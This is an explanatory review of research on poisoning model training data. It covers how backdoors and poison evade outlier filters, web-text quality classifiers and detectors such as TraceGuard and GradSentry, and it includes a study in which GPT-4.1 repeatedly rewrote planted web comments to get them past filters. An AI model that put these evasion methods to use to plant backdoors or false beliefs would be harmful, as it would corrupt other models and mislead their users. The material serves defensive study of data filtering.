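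Experiments at both budgets are consistent with this. Koh and colleagues report that, with 30% poison, the 2017 attack raised the error on the handwritten digits by 39 percentage points because it shifted the class averages until the slab filter was useless. At the same budget, their own influence attack raised the error by 1.1 points when it treated the filter as fixed and by 7.5 points when it repeatedly updated F to account for the poison. On Enron with 3% poison, the same updating added only a few points.

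The 2017 paper also gave developers a way to calculate an upper limit on the harm that any attack could do to a given dataset. With the centre and slab filters in place, the limit was low for the digits at small budgets, and to a lesser extent for the dogs and fish. Such a limit is more useful than a test against known attacks because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But the method could not certify the two text models, Enron and IMDB.

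A web poisoner can supply nowhere near 30% of the training data. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents were far too small a share to shift any average. A nearest-neighbour test is still vulnerable at that scale, because its result depends on how many similar documents are nearby, however large the rest of the dataset is. Fitted filters do have one advantage for the developer, which is that their results depend on everyone else's data, and the poisoner would have to guess what that data is. With a fixed public filter, a poisoner can find out for certain whether a draft passes.

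### Hiding inside a neural network

The three approximations work best with simple models. A neural network's training loss is not convex, so training may end at many different solutions, and poison that works from one random starting point may fail from another. The filters also differ, since many look for clusters in a trained network's internal activations. To pass such a filter, poison must produce activations like those of clean data, though the poisoned examples themselves may look odd.

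Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, showed that an attacker who controls the training can build poison that passes a known filter. They put a small white square on 5% of the training images and labelled those images as one chosen class. They trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell poisoned images from clean ones by the activations they produced in the main network. The main network learned to classify images while making the discriminator fail.

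Tan and Shokri tested their backdoor on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. A filter called spectral signatures scored each image by how far its activations lay along the direction of greatest variation, and removed the highest scorers. Against an ordinary backdoor, the filter left 54 of 2,241 poisoned images, and after a network was retrained on the remaining data, the trigger worked only 1.5% of the time. Against Tan and Shokri's version, the filter removed more than half of the poisoned images but left 1,050, and the trigger still worked 97.3% of the time after retraining.

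A poisoner on the web could not carry out this attack, because the disguise was in the network's parameters. The images were the same ones used for the ordinary backdoor, so if a developer trained a new network on them and took the activations from that network, the filter would work as it did against the ordinary backdoor. The attack is more relevant to someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger.

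Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, achieved a similar effect by changing only the training data. They reasoned that poison forms a cluster because the network learns to treat the trigger as an overwhelming signal. To prevent this, they added some images with the trigger and correct labels, so the network had to use the rest of the picture as well as the trigger. They also made the triggers weaker and more varied in training, then used the full trigger at test time so that the attack would still work.

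The main test used 150 mislabelled images, equal in number to 0.3% of CIFAR-10's training set. SPECTRE, the best of the four filters tested, removed between 96.4% and 100% of the poison from six ordinary attacks. It removed 6.9% of the poison from one adaptive attack and none from the other. After retraining on the filtered data, the ordinary backdoors worked at most 7.7% of the time, while the adaptive ones worked 69.0% and 94.8% of the time. The other three filters removed no more than 13.3% of the adaptive poison.

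Qi and colleagues measured the drawback of the disguise for one of their two attacks by varying the number of correctly labelled trigger images.

| Correctly labelled trigger images | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Attack success, no filter | Attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.3% | 89.0% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 45.3% | 86.5% | 29.2% |
| 150 | 6.9% | 76.5% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 0% | 74.1% | 78.2% |
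| 450 | 0% | 56.5% | 62.8% |

(Success is slightly higher after filtering in the last two rows, probably because results vary between training runs.) The added images weaken the backdoor, but up to about 200 of them, the attacker gains far more from evading the filter than it loses in backdoor strength. Beyond that, the filter already misses everything, so extra images mostly just weaken the attack. Evading the filter lowered this attack's success by roughly 15 points, a real loss but not enough to make the attack impractical.

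The attack also works only up to a certain size. When Qi and colleagues raised the number of mislabelled images towards 1,000, the filters began to detect them again, because a pattern repeated that often leaves a strong signal whatever the attacker does. Small size alone did not hide an attack, since SPECTRE removed 84% of the poison from an ordinary attack that used only 50 images. Someone who already knew which images were poisoned could still see a difference between even the well-disguised poison and clean data, so a better filter might find it.

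### Poison that passes without being fitted to the filter

The attack in *Witches' Brew*, by contrast, got past an outlier test it wasn't designed to satisfy. The attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular image, such as a picture of an otter that it should label "dog". Geiping and colleagues slightly alter correctly labelled pictures of dogs so that training on them pushes the model's parameters in the same direction as training on the otter picture labelled "dog" would. The only constraint is a limit on how much each pixel can change, so that people won't notice the alterations.

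In the filtering test, the poison made up 4% of CIFAR-10's training set, or 2,000 images. The results below are averages over six runs.

| Share of images removed | Poison removed by the outlier test | Poison removed by random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 248 | 200 |
| 20% | 467 | 400 |

At the first setting, the test's recall was 12.4%, where chance would give 10%. About half of the images it removed were clean.

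The poison passed the filter without being designed to, because small changes meant to escape human attention also leave an image close to normal by many statistical measures. But the conditions favoured the attacker. All the poison was in one class of 5,000 images and made up 40% of that class, and an outlier test is unlikely to work when nearly half the data are outliers. The result is weak evidence of how a filter would handle a few hundred poisoned documents among billions.

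### How well people and tools pick out clean data

Many poison detectors avoid fitting to poisoned data by comparing each example with a small reference set that the developer believes to be clean. In *Meta-Sift*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when that belief is wrong. One detector found 99.95% of the poison in an ordinary backdoor attack when all 100 of its reference images were clean, but only 3.11% when one of them was poisoned. Other defences were less fragile, but all five they tested became much worse when a small part of the reference set was bad.

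It therefore matters whether anyone can assemble a clean reference set from untrusted data. Zeng and colleagues had five automated tools each choose the 100 images per class that looked cleanest. Several did worse than random choice. With one kind of mislabelling, two of the tools produced selections that were about 70% clean, while a random selection would be 83.3% clean. In the most extreme case, all 100 images that a tool chose for the attacked class were poisoned, although 90% of the images in that class were clean. Presumably the poisoned images were more typical of the class than the clean ones by that tool's measure.

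Human labellers were good at spotting wrong labels but poor at spotting altered pictures with correct labels. Forty-eight professional data labellers each reviewed 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of which were poisoned in one of 16 ways. They caught about 92% of the images where only the label was wrong and 89% of those with both a wrong label and an altered picture. When only the picture had changed, they missed more than 86%, which is close to guessing. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images.

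CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and people may spot poison more easily in text. The people who checked Poison Fountain's output agreed closely with one another, which suggests this, but they were looking for errors, and poisoned text doesn't have to contain any.

Zeng and colleagues' own tool did better than both the people and the existing tools. It looks for a split of the data where a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other, on the theory that poison follows a different pattern from clean data. Across a wide range of attacks, it selected reference sets with no poison. But the theory comes from existing attacks, and a poisoner who knew the method would try to make the two patterns as similar as possible.

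### Testing a filter against someone who has read about it

The same argument applies to outlier tests in general. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, note that a poisoner can design poison to minimise any measure of abnormality a filter uses. Publishing a filter's scoring rule therefore helps an attacker, but some filters may still work, because the poison must do harm as well as score low. For the handwritten digits, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang showed that very little low-scoring poison would do harm.

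The argument does undermine a recall figure based only on older attacks. SPECTRE would have looked almost perfect if Qi and colleagues had tested only the six ordinary attacks. So even very high recall against known attacks would not show how a newer detector, such as TraceGuard or GradSentry (both from 2026), would do against a poisoner who had studied it. A convincing test would let the attacker redesign the poison around the detector, limit the attacker to what a real poisoner controls, and retrain the model on whatever gets through. Retraining matters because recall alone can mislead. Spectral signatures removed more than half of Tan and Shokri's poison, but the backdoor still worked 97.3% of the time.

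## Passing the quality classifiers used on web text

Nobody appears to have run a test that demanding on the quality classifiers that select web text, though two studies from 2026 cover parts of it. In one, researchers rewrote whole documents, and the classifiers then accepted thousands they had previously rejected. In the other, researchers could change only a comment on somebody else's page, and repeated rewriting did not significantly raise the share that passed.

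### What the score measures

Developers want pages that will make a model more capable, but the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers don't measure this directly. The DCLM classifier scores how closely a page resembles tidy answers, and the FineWeb-Edu classifier predicts how a larger model would rate the page's educational value. A page can score well on either measure and still be worthless or harmful for training.

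Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, worked out what a classifier of the DCLM type measures. Such a classifier learns to tell a reference set of good documents from ordinary web pages. If it does this as well as possible, the score of a document x is

s(x) = g(x) / (g(x) + w(x)),

where g(x) is how common documents like x are in the reference set and w(x) is how common they are on the web. Only the ratio of the two matters. Suppose one style makes up 2% of the reference set and 1% of the web. It scores 2/3, or 0.67. Another style makes up 0.5% of the reference set and 0.05% of the web, and it scores 0.91, although it is four times rarer among the good documents. So a page can score well partly because it is unlike ordinary web pages.

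The team trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly selective subsets of web data. With most reference sets, accuracy on a school science test kept rising as the filter became stricter. But past a certain point, the models usually got worse at predicting the reference documents, which is odd if the filter works by finding text similar to them.

Nait Saada and colleagues also tried a more demanding test of quality. If some documents are cleaner than others, a model trained on the clean ones should do better than a model trained on the dirty ones, even when both are tested on dirty text. This mostly held when the researchers made documents dirty by shuffling their words, but not when they ranked documents by classifier score. They conclude that the score is closer to a measure of style or subject than of quality.

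In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a quality filter's benefit comes from the mix of topics and formats it selects. They sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. Filtering with FineWeb-Edu raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average score on nine tasks from 51.6% to 54.2%. When they matched only the filter's mix of topics and formats, ignoring its scores for individual pages, they kept up to 84% of that gain.

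The DCLM classifier raised the average to 55.1%, and copying its mix of topics and formats worked much less well, so the classifier must respond to something finer than topic and format. It may respond to answer-like phrasing, since its reference set consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes a classifier, trained with the same recipe, that may have learned to treat news articles and other text not in question-and-answer form as low quality.

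Style and subject are reasonable signs of useful text when authors don't choose them to pass the classifier, so developers lose little by relying on them in that case. A poisoner's subject depends on what the model has to learn from the poison, but the poisoner can write in any style.

### Rewriting the whole document

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, measured how much style alone can change a document's score. They drew 100,000 random documents from FineWeb and had a large model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite each one in the style of Wikipedia. The model had to keep every fact, add nothing new and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

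| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Newly admitted at threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Just over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

(The paper's abstract gives the FineWeb-Edu share as about 7%, while the body gives 6%.)

Six per cent is a substantial share because few documents pass at this threshold to begin with. The FineWeb-Edu dataset holds 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%. If the share of documents is similar, rewriting would increase the number that pass by about two-thirds. At the stricter threshold of 4, the FineWeb-Edu classifier still wrongly admitted about 1% of the rewritten documents and did worse than the other two classifiers, although its average score had changed the least.

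The effect varies across the paper's examples. A note about a cup of tea with chocolate chips rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3, enough to enter FineWeb-Edu. A post inviting readers to reply with a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, still too low to be included. A classroom exercise on binary code already scored 4.17 and hardly changed. The average score rose in each of the 26 subject areas the researchers checked.

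Part of the increase is legitimate by the classifier's own standard. The prompt behind the FineWeb-Edu ratings awards points for clear, consistent writing and marks down disorganised pages, so a tidier version of the same page deserves a slightly higher score. But rewriting doesn't make the tea any more relevant to the school curriculum, so the tea shouldn't earn extra points.

Some of the inflation in the scores seems to come from the model that produced the ratings. Three students rated each of 100 documents using the FineWeb-Edu prompt, and their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. The gap is probably smaller on typical web pages. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose documents whose scores had changed most when rewritten, then balanced the sample across the model's ratings. This made high ratings more common in the sample than on the web, and a wrong rating at the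 top of the scale can only be too high.

The documents in the study were ordinary web pages, and nobody trained a model on the results. Rewriting also left the classifier's decision unchanged for more than nine in ten documents. But the rewriting model had to preserve each page's content, and it had only one attempt and no access to the score. A poisoner who controls a whole page has none of these restrictions, and so could probably get well over 6% of documents admitted.

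### Faulty text with good scores

Poison Fountain, the service that feeds crawlers faulty text and code, produces poison that can score well on these classifiers. Zhang and colleagues found at least one defect in nearly 70% of the text samples they checked by hand. Yet the service's text averaged 1.21 on a FineWeb-Edu classifier, compared with 1.14 for FineWeb itself. The DCLM classifier would have kept 42.6% of the service's text but only 11.2% of real English pages from a raw crawl. Most of the text imitates technical documentation, which may explain the high educational scores.

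A good score was not enough to get the text through a complete pipeline, however.

| Text | DCLM pipeline | FineWeb pipeline | C4 pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 0.1% | 13.0% | 50.8% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.2% | 0.3% | 55.3% |
| Raw crawl, all languages | 0.2% | 8.7% | 15.3% |

(C4 is an older dataset with simpler rules.) Most of the removals came from one rule, which requires most of the words in a document to contain a letter. Documentation is full of numbers and symbols, and the rule removed genuine documentation even more often than fake. The classifier scored mostly wrong text highly, and a crude rule removed it for a reason unrelated to the errors. A developer can't rely on that happening when an attacker has read the rules.

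Zhang and colleagues also ran poisoned documents from three published attacks through the filters, along with clean versions of the same documents. The pass rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. In one attack, a rare word used as a trigger lowered the pass rate by 3.4 points, but the entire drop came from a test for improbable wording that the published pipelines don't include.

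### From a comment box to a training set

All of this assumes that the poisoner controls the page. Graf and colleagues studied someone who can only add a comment to other people's pages. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies the pass rates at each stage of the comment's route, which gives the 0.13% reported in the first section. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.)

A scan of 181,857 pages in a late-2025 crawl found that 3.4% had comments. Removing duplicate documents did not change the estimate. To check that the simulation was realistic, the team posted comments on their own private copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, and found the comments intact in the extracted text.

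Getting 250 poisoned documents into the data would take about 190,000 attempts, most of which would fail because the page has no comment section. On pages that do have one, 71.9% of comments survive extraction and 5.5% of those survive filtering. An attacker who targeted only these pages would need to place about 250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300 comments.

Other assumptions make poisoning look easier than it is. The 3.4% includes every page with a detectable comment system, whether or not a stranger can post there. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 (23%) accepted comments from people without an account. A crawler also has to revisit the page after the comment is posted. The estimate covers only Dolma 3's pipeline, and others may be stricter.

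Graf and colleagues used the same method to rule out another route, placing text on other people's pages through advertisements. They examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. None contained a text advertisement, and about 93% were empty placeholders because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared, but inside isolated frames that keep their content out of the page's text. The few slots with readable text held automatic topic suggestions or stray code, none of it written by an advertiser.

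### Why rewriting the comment didn't help

Graf and colleagues then gave the attacker feedback. They asked GPT-4.1 to write a comment that would convey a given message and pass the filters. They placed the comment on a simulated page and ran the page through the public pipeline. GPT-4.1 then saw the result and tried again, for several rounds. The messages were false claims (for example, that gravity does not exist in Australia), slurs on public figures, and statements meant to confuse a model about who made it. The comments' survival rate did not rise significantly over the rounds.

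This result is surprising, given how much rewriting helped in the Wikipedia-style study. The paper doesn't establish the reason, so the explanation that follows is inference.

The likeliest explanation is that the filters score the page as a whole. Dolma 3's quality classifier uses fastText, which averages the contributions of all the words and word pairs in a document and turns the average into a score. Let f be the comment's share of the page, c the average contribution of its words and r the average for the rest. The page's average is then

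(1 − f)r + fc.

A 37-word comment on a page with 1,000 other words has f ≈ 0.036, so the comment's average has to move about 28 times as far as the page's average. Many of the rules also apply to the page as a whole, and no wording of a short comment will make a page pass if it fails them. The classifiers in the Wikipedia-style study take at most 512 tokens of input, which might not include a comment at the bottom of a long article.

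This explanation fits both the finding that planted comments survived about as often as the natural ones they replaced and the Wikipedia-style study, which rewrote the whole document. If it is right, a commenter's choice of page matters far more than their choice of words, and the null result is no reason to worry less about people who own the page.

Low thresholds are another possible explanation. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the model that used this pipeline, describes ranking pages by quality within each of 24 topics and, in its illustrated example, discarding the bottom 40%. The one successful comment that Graf and colleagues print was on a page that scored about 300 times the threshold for its topic, so better wording could not have changed the result. Yet more than half of the pages that reached the quality classifier in the main experiment failed it, so the threshold can't have been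 low for all of them. Perhaps scores are so spread out that few pages are close enough to the threshold for a comment to change the result.

Thresholds also vary widely between developers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) selected the best of its pretraining web data with a DCLM classifier cutoff that kept about 65.6%. FineWeb-Edu kept 20.3% at a threshold of 2 and 5.8% at a threshold of 3. Rewriting a page might help more at a cutoff that strict, at least for someone who controls it.

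The first attempt may also have been as good as a comment can be. GPT-4.1 writes fluently, and its first-round instructions already told it to get past the filters. The experiment therefore measured only the benefit of further rounds, not the whole benefit of adapting to the filter. A better optimiser or more informative feedback might also have led to improvements that GPT-4.1 missed. Repeating the loop on pages the attacker writes in full would help separate these explanations.

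### When a high score brings extra copies

In the Olmo 3 pipeline, a page's quality score affects how often it appears in the training data, as well as whether it is included at all. The developers found that, when good data was limited, repeating the best pages gave better results than keeping one copy of everything above a cutoff. In their example, the top 5% of pages appear seven times, the maximum allowed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a scheme modelled on this one, with twenty quality tiers.

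For a poisoner, this changes the condition n × p ≥ k from the first section, where n was the number of documents submitted, p the pass rate and k the number the model has to see. With several tiers, it becomes

n × (p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + …) ≥ k,

where p₁ is the share of the poison that lands in the first tier, m₁ is the number of copies the developer makes of pages in that tier, and so on. If every document landed in the top tier, 36 of them would give the model 252 exposures. Seven copies of one document may well teach less than seven different documents, and nobody has tested this for poison. Still, a poisoner who can raise a score has a reason to go on raising it after the page has passed, and a pass rate alone would miss the effect.

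### What the comments did to the models

Graf and colleagues tested whether such comments affect a model by training models of five sizes on web data from Dolma 3. For each of three pairs of rival brands, such as Boeing and Airbus, they planted 40 short questions with answers that praised one brand. They used 20 other questions to test which brand the model gave a higher probability in a favourable answer. They repeated the test after fine-tuning every model on clean instructions and conversations.

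The table shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned model preferred the attacker's brand than a clean model of the same size did. The rates are shares of training tokens.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
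| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, the high poisoning rate affected every model by about the same amount, perhaps because the effect had reached its maximum. The low rate affected larger models more. Larger models also trained on more text, so at the same percentage, the largest model trained on about twenty times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest.

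Tuning shrank the effect and removed most of the benefit of using more poison. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a hundred times as much poison raised the remaining shift only from 2.3 points to 2.6. The 709-million-parameter model kept less of the effect than the larger one at both poisoning rates, which suggests that differences of a point or two are noise.

The main runs used comments laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, a format that a filter could easily spot. The team also tested a plainer question-and-answer layout and a version with no labels. All three shifted the largest model by 18 to 19 points before tuning. After tuning, a shift of a little over 2 points remained for the two labelled versions and none for the unlabelled one.

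These experiments used much more poison than the 190,000 pages in the HalfLife estimate would supply. The largest model trained on roughly 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest rate meant about 520,000 poisoned tokens, or some 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, placing that many comments would take nearly 8 million attempts, and the shift after tuning would be about 2 points. Changing a finished model's opinion of a brand through comments therefore looks far less practical than one would expect from the 250-document figure. Results might differ for larger models and other kinds of poison.

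### When the developer does the rewriting

Developers also use language models to rewrite messy web pages into better training data. Graf and colleagues tested how this rewriting affects poison. They took pages that had passed the filters, added four kinds of poison and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Each test used 257 to 310 documents.

| What had to survive | Documents in which it did |
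|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
| The trigger for an unsafe answer | 6.7% |
| A claim that one brand is better than its rival | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing preserves meaning but destroys whatever depends on exact characters. About two-thirds of the plain claims survived, as did 70.0% of the unsafe answers, although their triggers were nearly always gone. Those triggers were artificial strings, and an ordinary file path like the one Hu and colleagues used might survive more often because it carries meaning that a careful paraphrase should preserve.

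In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning data of four models with five kinds of backdoor, then paraphrased the data before training. Paraphrasing lowered the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 41.0%. Against poison with no trigger, which taught the models to comply with harmful requests, it lowered the average only from about 69% to 62%, and it did not help for two of the models.

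The two averages fell to about 31% when the rewriting model was also given similar examples from a trusted dataset. Part of that improvement probably comes from replacing harmful requests with harmless ones. The method may do less against a false claim about an aircraft maker, which doesn't look harmful. A developer would also need trusted examples on every subject the web covers.

The order of rewriting and filtering also matters. According to Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, earlier projects rewrote only documents that had already passed the filter. If a developer rewrote documents before scoring them, the Wikipedia style would raise the scores of false claims along with everything else, which would help a poisoner's documents pass the filter.

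### Checking where text came from

Most of the defences that Graf and colleagues propose check where text came from, because wording is easy to change. They did not test any of these defences.

The most direct defence is comment-aware extraction, in which the extraction program recognises comments and either drops them or filters them separately. Dropping them would close this route wherever the program recognised the comment section, but it would also discard a lot of useful text, including discussions like the Reddit explanations that the DCLM classifier learned from as examples of good writing. Filtering them separately keeps the useful ones, but it could backfire if the filter is another quality classifier. A comment's author would then control all of the text being scored, as in the Wikipedia-style study, instead of a small part of somebody else's page, and rewriting might start to work.

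Provenance checks avoid that problem because they don't depend on a page's wording. A developer could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. This would also penalize honest sites with open forms, and a determined poisoner could register accounts elsewhere. A developer could also compare snapshots of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added comments with suspicion. This would catch a sudden campaign on old articles, but new comments on old articles are often genuine, and the comparison is impossible for pages that appear in only one crawl.

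Website owners can make the first stage harder by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post and removing repetitive comments. About 85% of the pages with comments run on WordPress, so a change to its default settings could reach most of them. Owners already have reasons to keep spam off their sites, but most gain nothing directly from cleaner training data.

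## Whether passing the filter weakens the poison

Checking where text came from is little help to a developer who has already collected a dataset and knows few of its sources. That developer might still hope that disguise weakens poison. The hope rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Poison has to influence training, or it does nothing.
2. Influence leaves traces in the data that a filter could find.
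3. An attacker who removes the traces also removes the influence.

Every gain in evasion makes poison less effective if three claims are true: poison has to influence training, that influence has to be visible in the data, and hiding it weakens the poison considerably. Nobody disputes the first claim, but the other two are much less clear. In Qi and colleagues' work, disguising image backdoors lowered their success rate by only about 15 points.

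Attackers may still disguise poison if doing so makes it slightly less potent. Suppose a filter lets through 2% of undisguised poison and the model has to train on 250 poisoned documents for the attack to work. The attacker then needs 12,500 submissions. If a disguised version passes 98% of the time but is five times less potent, the model has to train on 1,250 documents, which takes about 1,280 submissions, roughly a tenth as many. Disguise would stop being worthwhile only if it made the poison 49 times less potent. The more undisguised poison a filter catches, the more potency an attacker can give up and still benefit from disguise.

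### Why effective poison tends to look alike

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, turn the argument into mathematics. Let ΔJ be the amount by which the poison strengthens the behaviour the attacker wants, and suppose the attack succeeds if ΔJ is at least κ. The poisoned examples share patterns, such as a trigger or a false association between two things. To a first approximation,

ΔJ = R + ε × (sum of I(z) over all patterns z),

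where ε is the poison's share of the data, I(z) is the contribution of the examples that share pattern z, and R is everything the approximation leaves out. Li and colleagues assume that R is too small to make the attack succeed alone. The patterns then have to supply the rest, and since the largest of several numbers is at least their average, some pattern must satisfy

I(z) ≥ (κ − |R|) / (ε|Z|),

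where |Z| is the number of patterns. The smaller the poison's share of the data, the more its strongest pattern has to contribute.

That contribution depends on whether the examples work together. Each example pushes the model's parameters in some direction during training, and this push is its gradient. A hundred pushes of length 1 in the same direction have an average of length 1. If they are all at right angles to one another, the average has a length of only 0.1. For a linear layer of a neural network, the similarity of two examples' gradients is

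⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ = ⟨hᵢ, hⱼ⟩ × ⟨δᵢ, δⱼ⟩,

where h is the layer's input for an example and δ is the direction in which training pushes the layer's output. Poison therefore works best when the model represents the examples alike and training corrects its output on them in the same way. A filter can't see either quantity before training, but it can look for examples that resemble one another in unusual ways.

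In a simple model, an attacker can hide almost any trace of the poison by weakening each example and supplying more of them, so evading the filter mainly requires more poison. Suppose only a fraction a of each example's push points towards the attacker's goal, and the rest is as varied as in ordinary data. Then m examples push a total of m × a towards the goal, and the shared part gives any two of them a similarity of only a². With a = 1, 100 examples give a total push of 100 and a similarity of 1. With a = 0.1, 1,000 examples give the same total push and a similarity of 0.01.

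### How TraceGuard searches for shared patterns

TraceGuard filters pairs of images and text before anyone trains a model on them. It uses CLIP, a public model that turns images and captions into lists of numbers, to find each example's nearest neighbours. If an attacker adds the same phrase to the captions of pictures of many different things, the captions will resemble one another while the pictures don't. Four of TraceGuard's six features measure such mismatches. The fifth measures how often an example's phrases recur in the dataset, and the sixth measures whether deleting a phrase makes the caption fit its neighbours better.

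TraceGuard builds five rankings from the six features rather than averaging them, because different attacks show up in different features and an average would hide a strong signal in one. For each example, it counts how many rankings put it in the top tenth. It then picks the ranking whose top examples also rank highly in the others, and selects examples from the top down to where that agreement fades. It adjusts the selection by looking for an uncommon phrase that many of the suspicious examples share, or for a sudden drop in the scores. The developer doesn't have to know how much of the data is poisoned.

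Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard had an average recall of 98.4% and a false positive rate of 5.4%. The alternative with the highest recall, which uses a model to check whether the picture and text are consistent, had a recall of 46.9% and a false positive rate of 23.0%. In models trained on the filtered data, the attacker's measure of success was at most 1% for 13 of the 19 attacks.

Li and colleagues also tested whether poison with more influence leaves larger traces. They weakened five of the attacks while keeping the amount of poison the same, and found that the stronger versions stood out more from clean data. This is direct evidence for the second premise, at least for attackers who are not trying to avoid detection by these features.

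High recall did not always stop an attack. TraceGuard found 91% of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP. When Li and colleagues removed only the poison it had found, the attack still succeeded 79.0% of the time, compared with 81.2% with no filtering and 1.6% with all the poison removed. Since less than a tenth of the poison was enough, this attacker could have disguised the poison even if doing so made it much weaker.

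### Attackers who knew how TraceGuard works

Li and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the method. The attacker could vary the wording of the poisoned captions, alter the images slightly so that they fitted their neighbours better, or do both. The table shows averages over three training runs for two of the attacks: BadCLIP++, which makes a model misclassify images, and Text-Guided Backdoor, which interferes with image search.

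| Attack and disguise | Recall | Success without filter | Success after filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++, original | 100% | 87.4% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++, four wordings | 100% | 87.3% | 9.0% |
| BadCLIP++, altered images | 99.7% | 8.8% | 9.4% |
| BadCLIP++, both | 1.0% | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, original | 100% | 26.5% | 1.6% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, two wordings | 12.7% | 33.9% | 16.5% |

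The combined disguise for BadCLIP++ looks like a clear case of evasion weakening an attack. The filter's recall fell to 1%, but the attack's success rate also fell, from 87.4% to 8.1%, not far above the 5.6% that remained when Li and colleagues removed all the poison.

The row above it suggests a different explanation. Altering the images had already ruined the attack while TraceGuard was still catching 99.7% of the poison, so the attack weakened before it began to evade the filter. The same thing happened with a third attack, MP-Nav, where altering the images cut success from 94.3% to 3.9% while recall was still 75%. The attacker had adjusted the images to suit their neighbours and the target text, without checking whether the attack still worked after training. An attacker who checked might have kept more of the attack's force. Li and colleagues say only that the result is consistent with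 disguise weakening an attack, and that it does not show that every successful disguise does so.

Text-Guided Backdoor shows no such weakening. With just two wordings, the filter's recall fell to 12.7%, and the attack succeeded 16.5% of the time after filtering, up from 1.6%. The disguise clearly didn't destroy the attack. Without a filter, the disguised version succeeded more often than the original, but its success rate varied so much between training runs (a standard deviation of 19 points) that the disguise might have made the attack somewhat stronger or somewhat weaker.

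### Traces that depend on the rest of the data

TraceGuard also missed undisguised poison. In a separate test by Li and colleagues, TraceGuard found all of the BadCLIP++ poison when it made up 20% of the data. At the four rates they tried below 5%, TraceGuard found none, although it removed 10% of the data each time.

The low rate can't be the whole explanation. In the main experiment, TraceGuard found all the poison from the same attack when it made up only about 0.3% of the data (calculated from the published removal figures). What else is in the dataset evidently matters too. When Li and colleagues mixed four attacks together, TraceGuard found at least 90% of the poison from three of them but less than 1% of the BadCLIP++ poison. In a mixture of two attacks, it found all the BadCLIP++ poison but less than 5% of the poison from a simple backdoor, though it had found all of that poison when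 the backdoor was the only attack. An attacker might be able to exploit this by planting a conspicuous attack as a decoy, which would require extra documents but wouldn't weaken the real poison.

The choice of CLIP version made as large a difference. Recall on BadCLIP++ was 100% with one version and 1% with another, although the poison and its influence on any model trained on it were the same in both cases. This is a serious problem for the second premise, because a trace may exist in the model the developer is about to train and still be invisible in the representations the filter uses.

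On data with no poison, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of each single-source dataset and 20% of a mixture of sources. Within that mixture, it removed 41% of the examples from one source and 6% of those from another. Ordinary captions also share patterns, and a developer could not tell from these removals that the dataset was clean.

### A trace in each example's gradient

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, look for a trace that doesn't depend on an example's neighbours. Their filter is for text used in fine-tuning. For each example, it computes the gradient at the model's last layer, which turns internal activations into word probabilities, and splits that gradient into its 16 strongest directions. If pⱼ is the share of the total strength in direction j, the score is

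H = −(sum of pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16.

The score is 0 if a single direction has all the strength and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned examples scored higher than clean ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to each poisoned example training the model on both the ordinary task and the response to the trigger, which spreads the example's gradient over more directions.

GradSentry found all the poison in every combination of four attacks and four question-answering datasets, and the backdoors never worked after filtering. On clean versions of the datasets, it removed 2.8% of the examples on average and 10.6% in the worst case.

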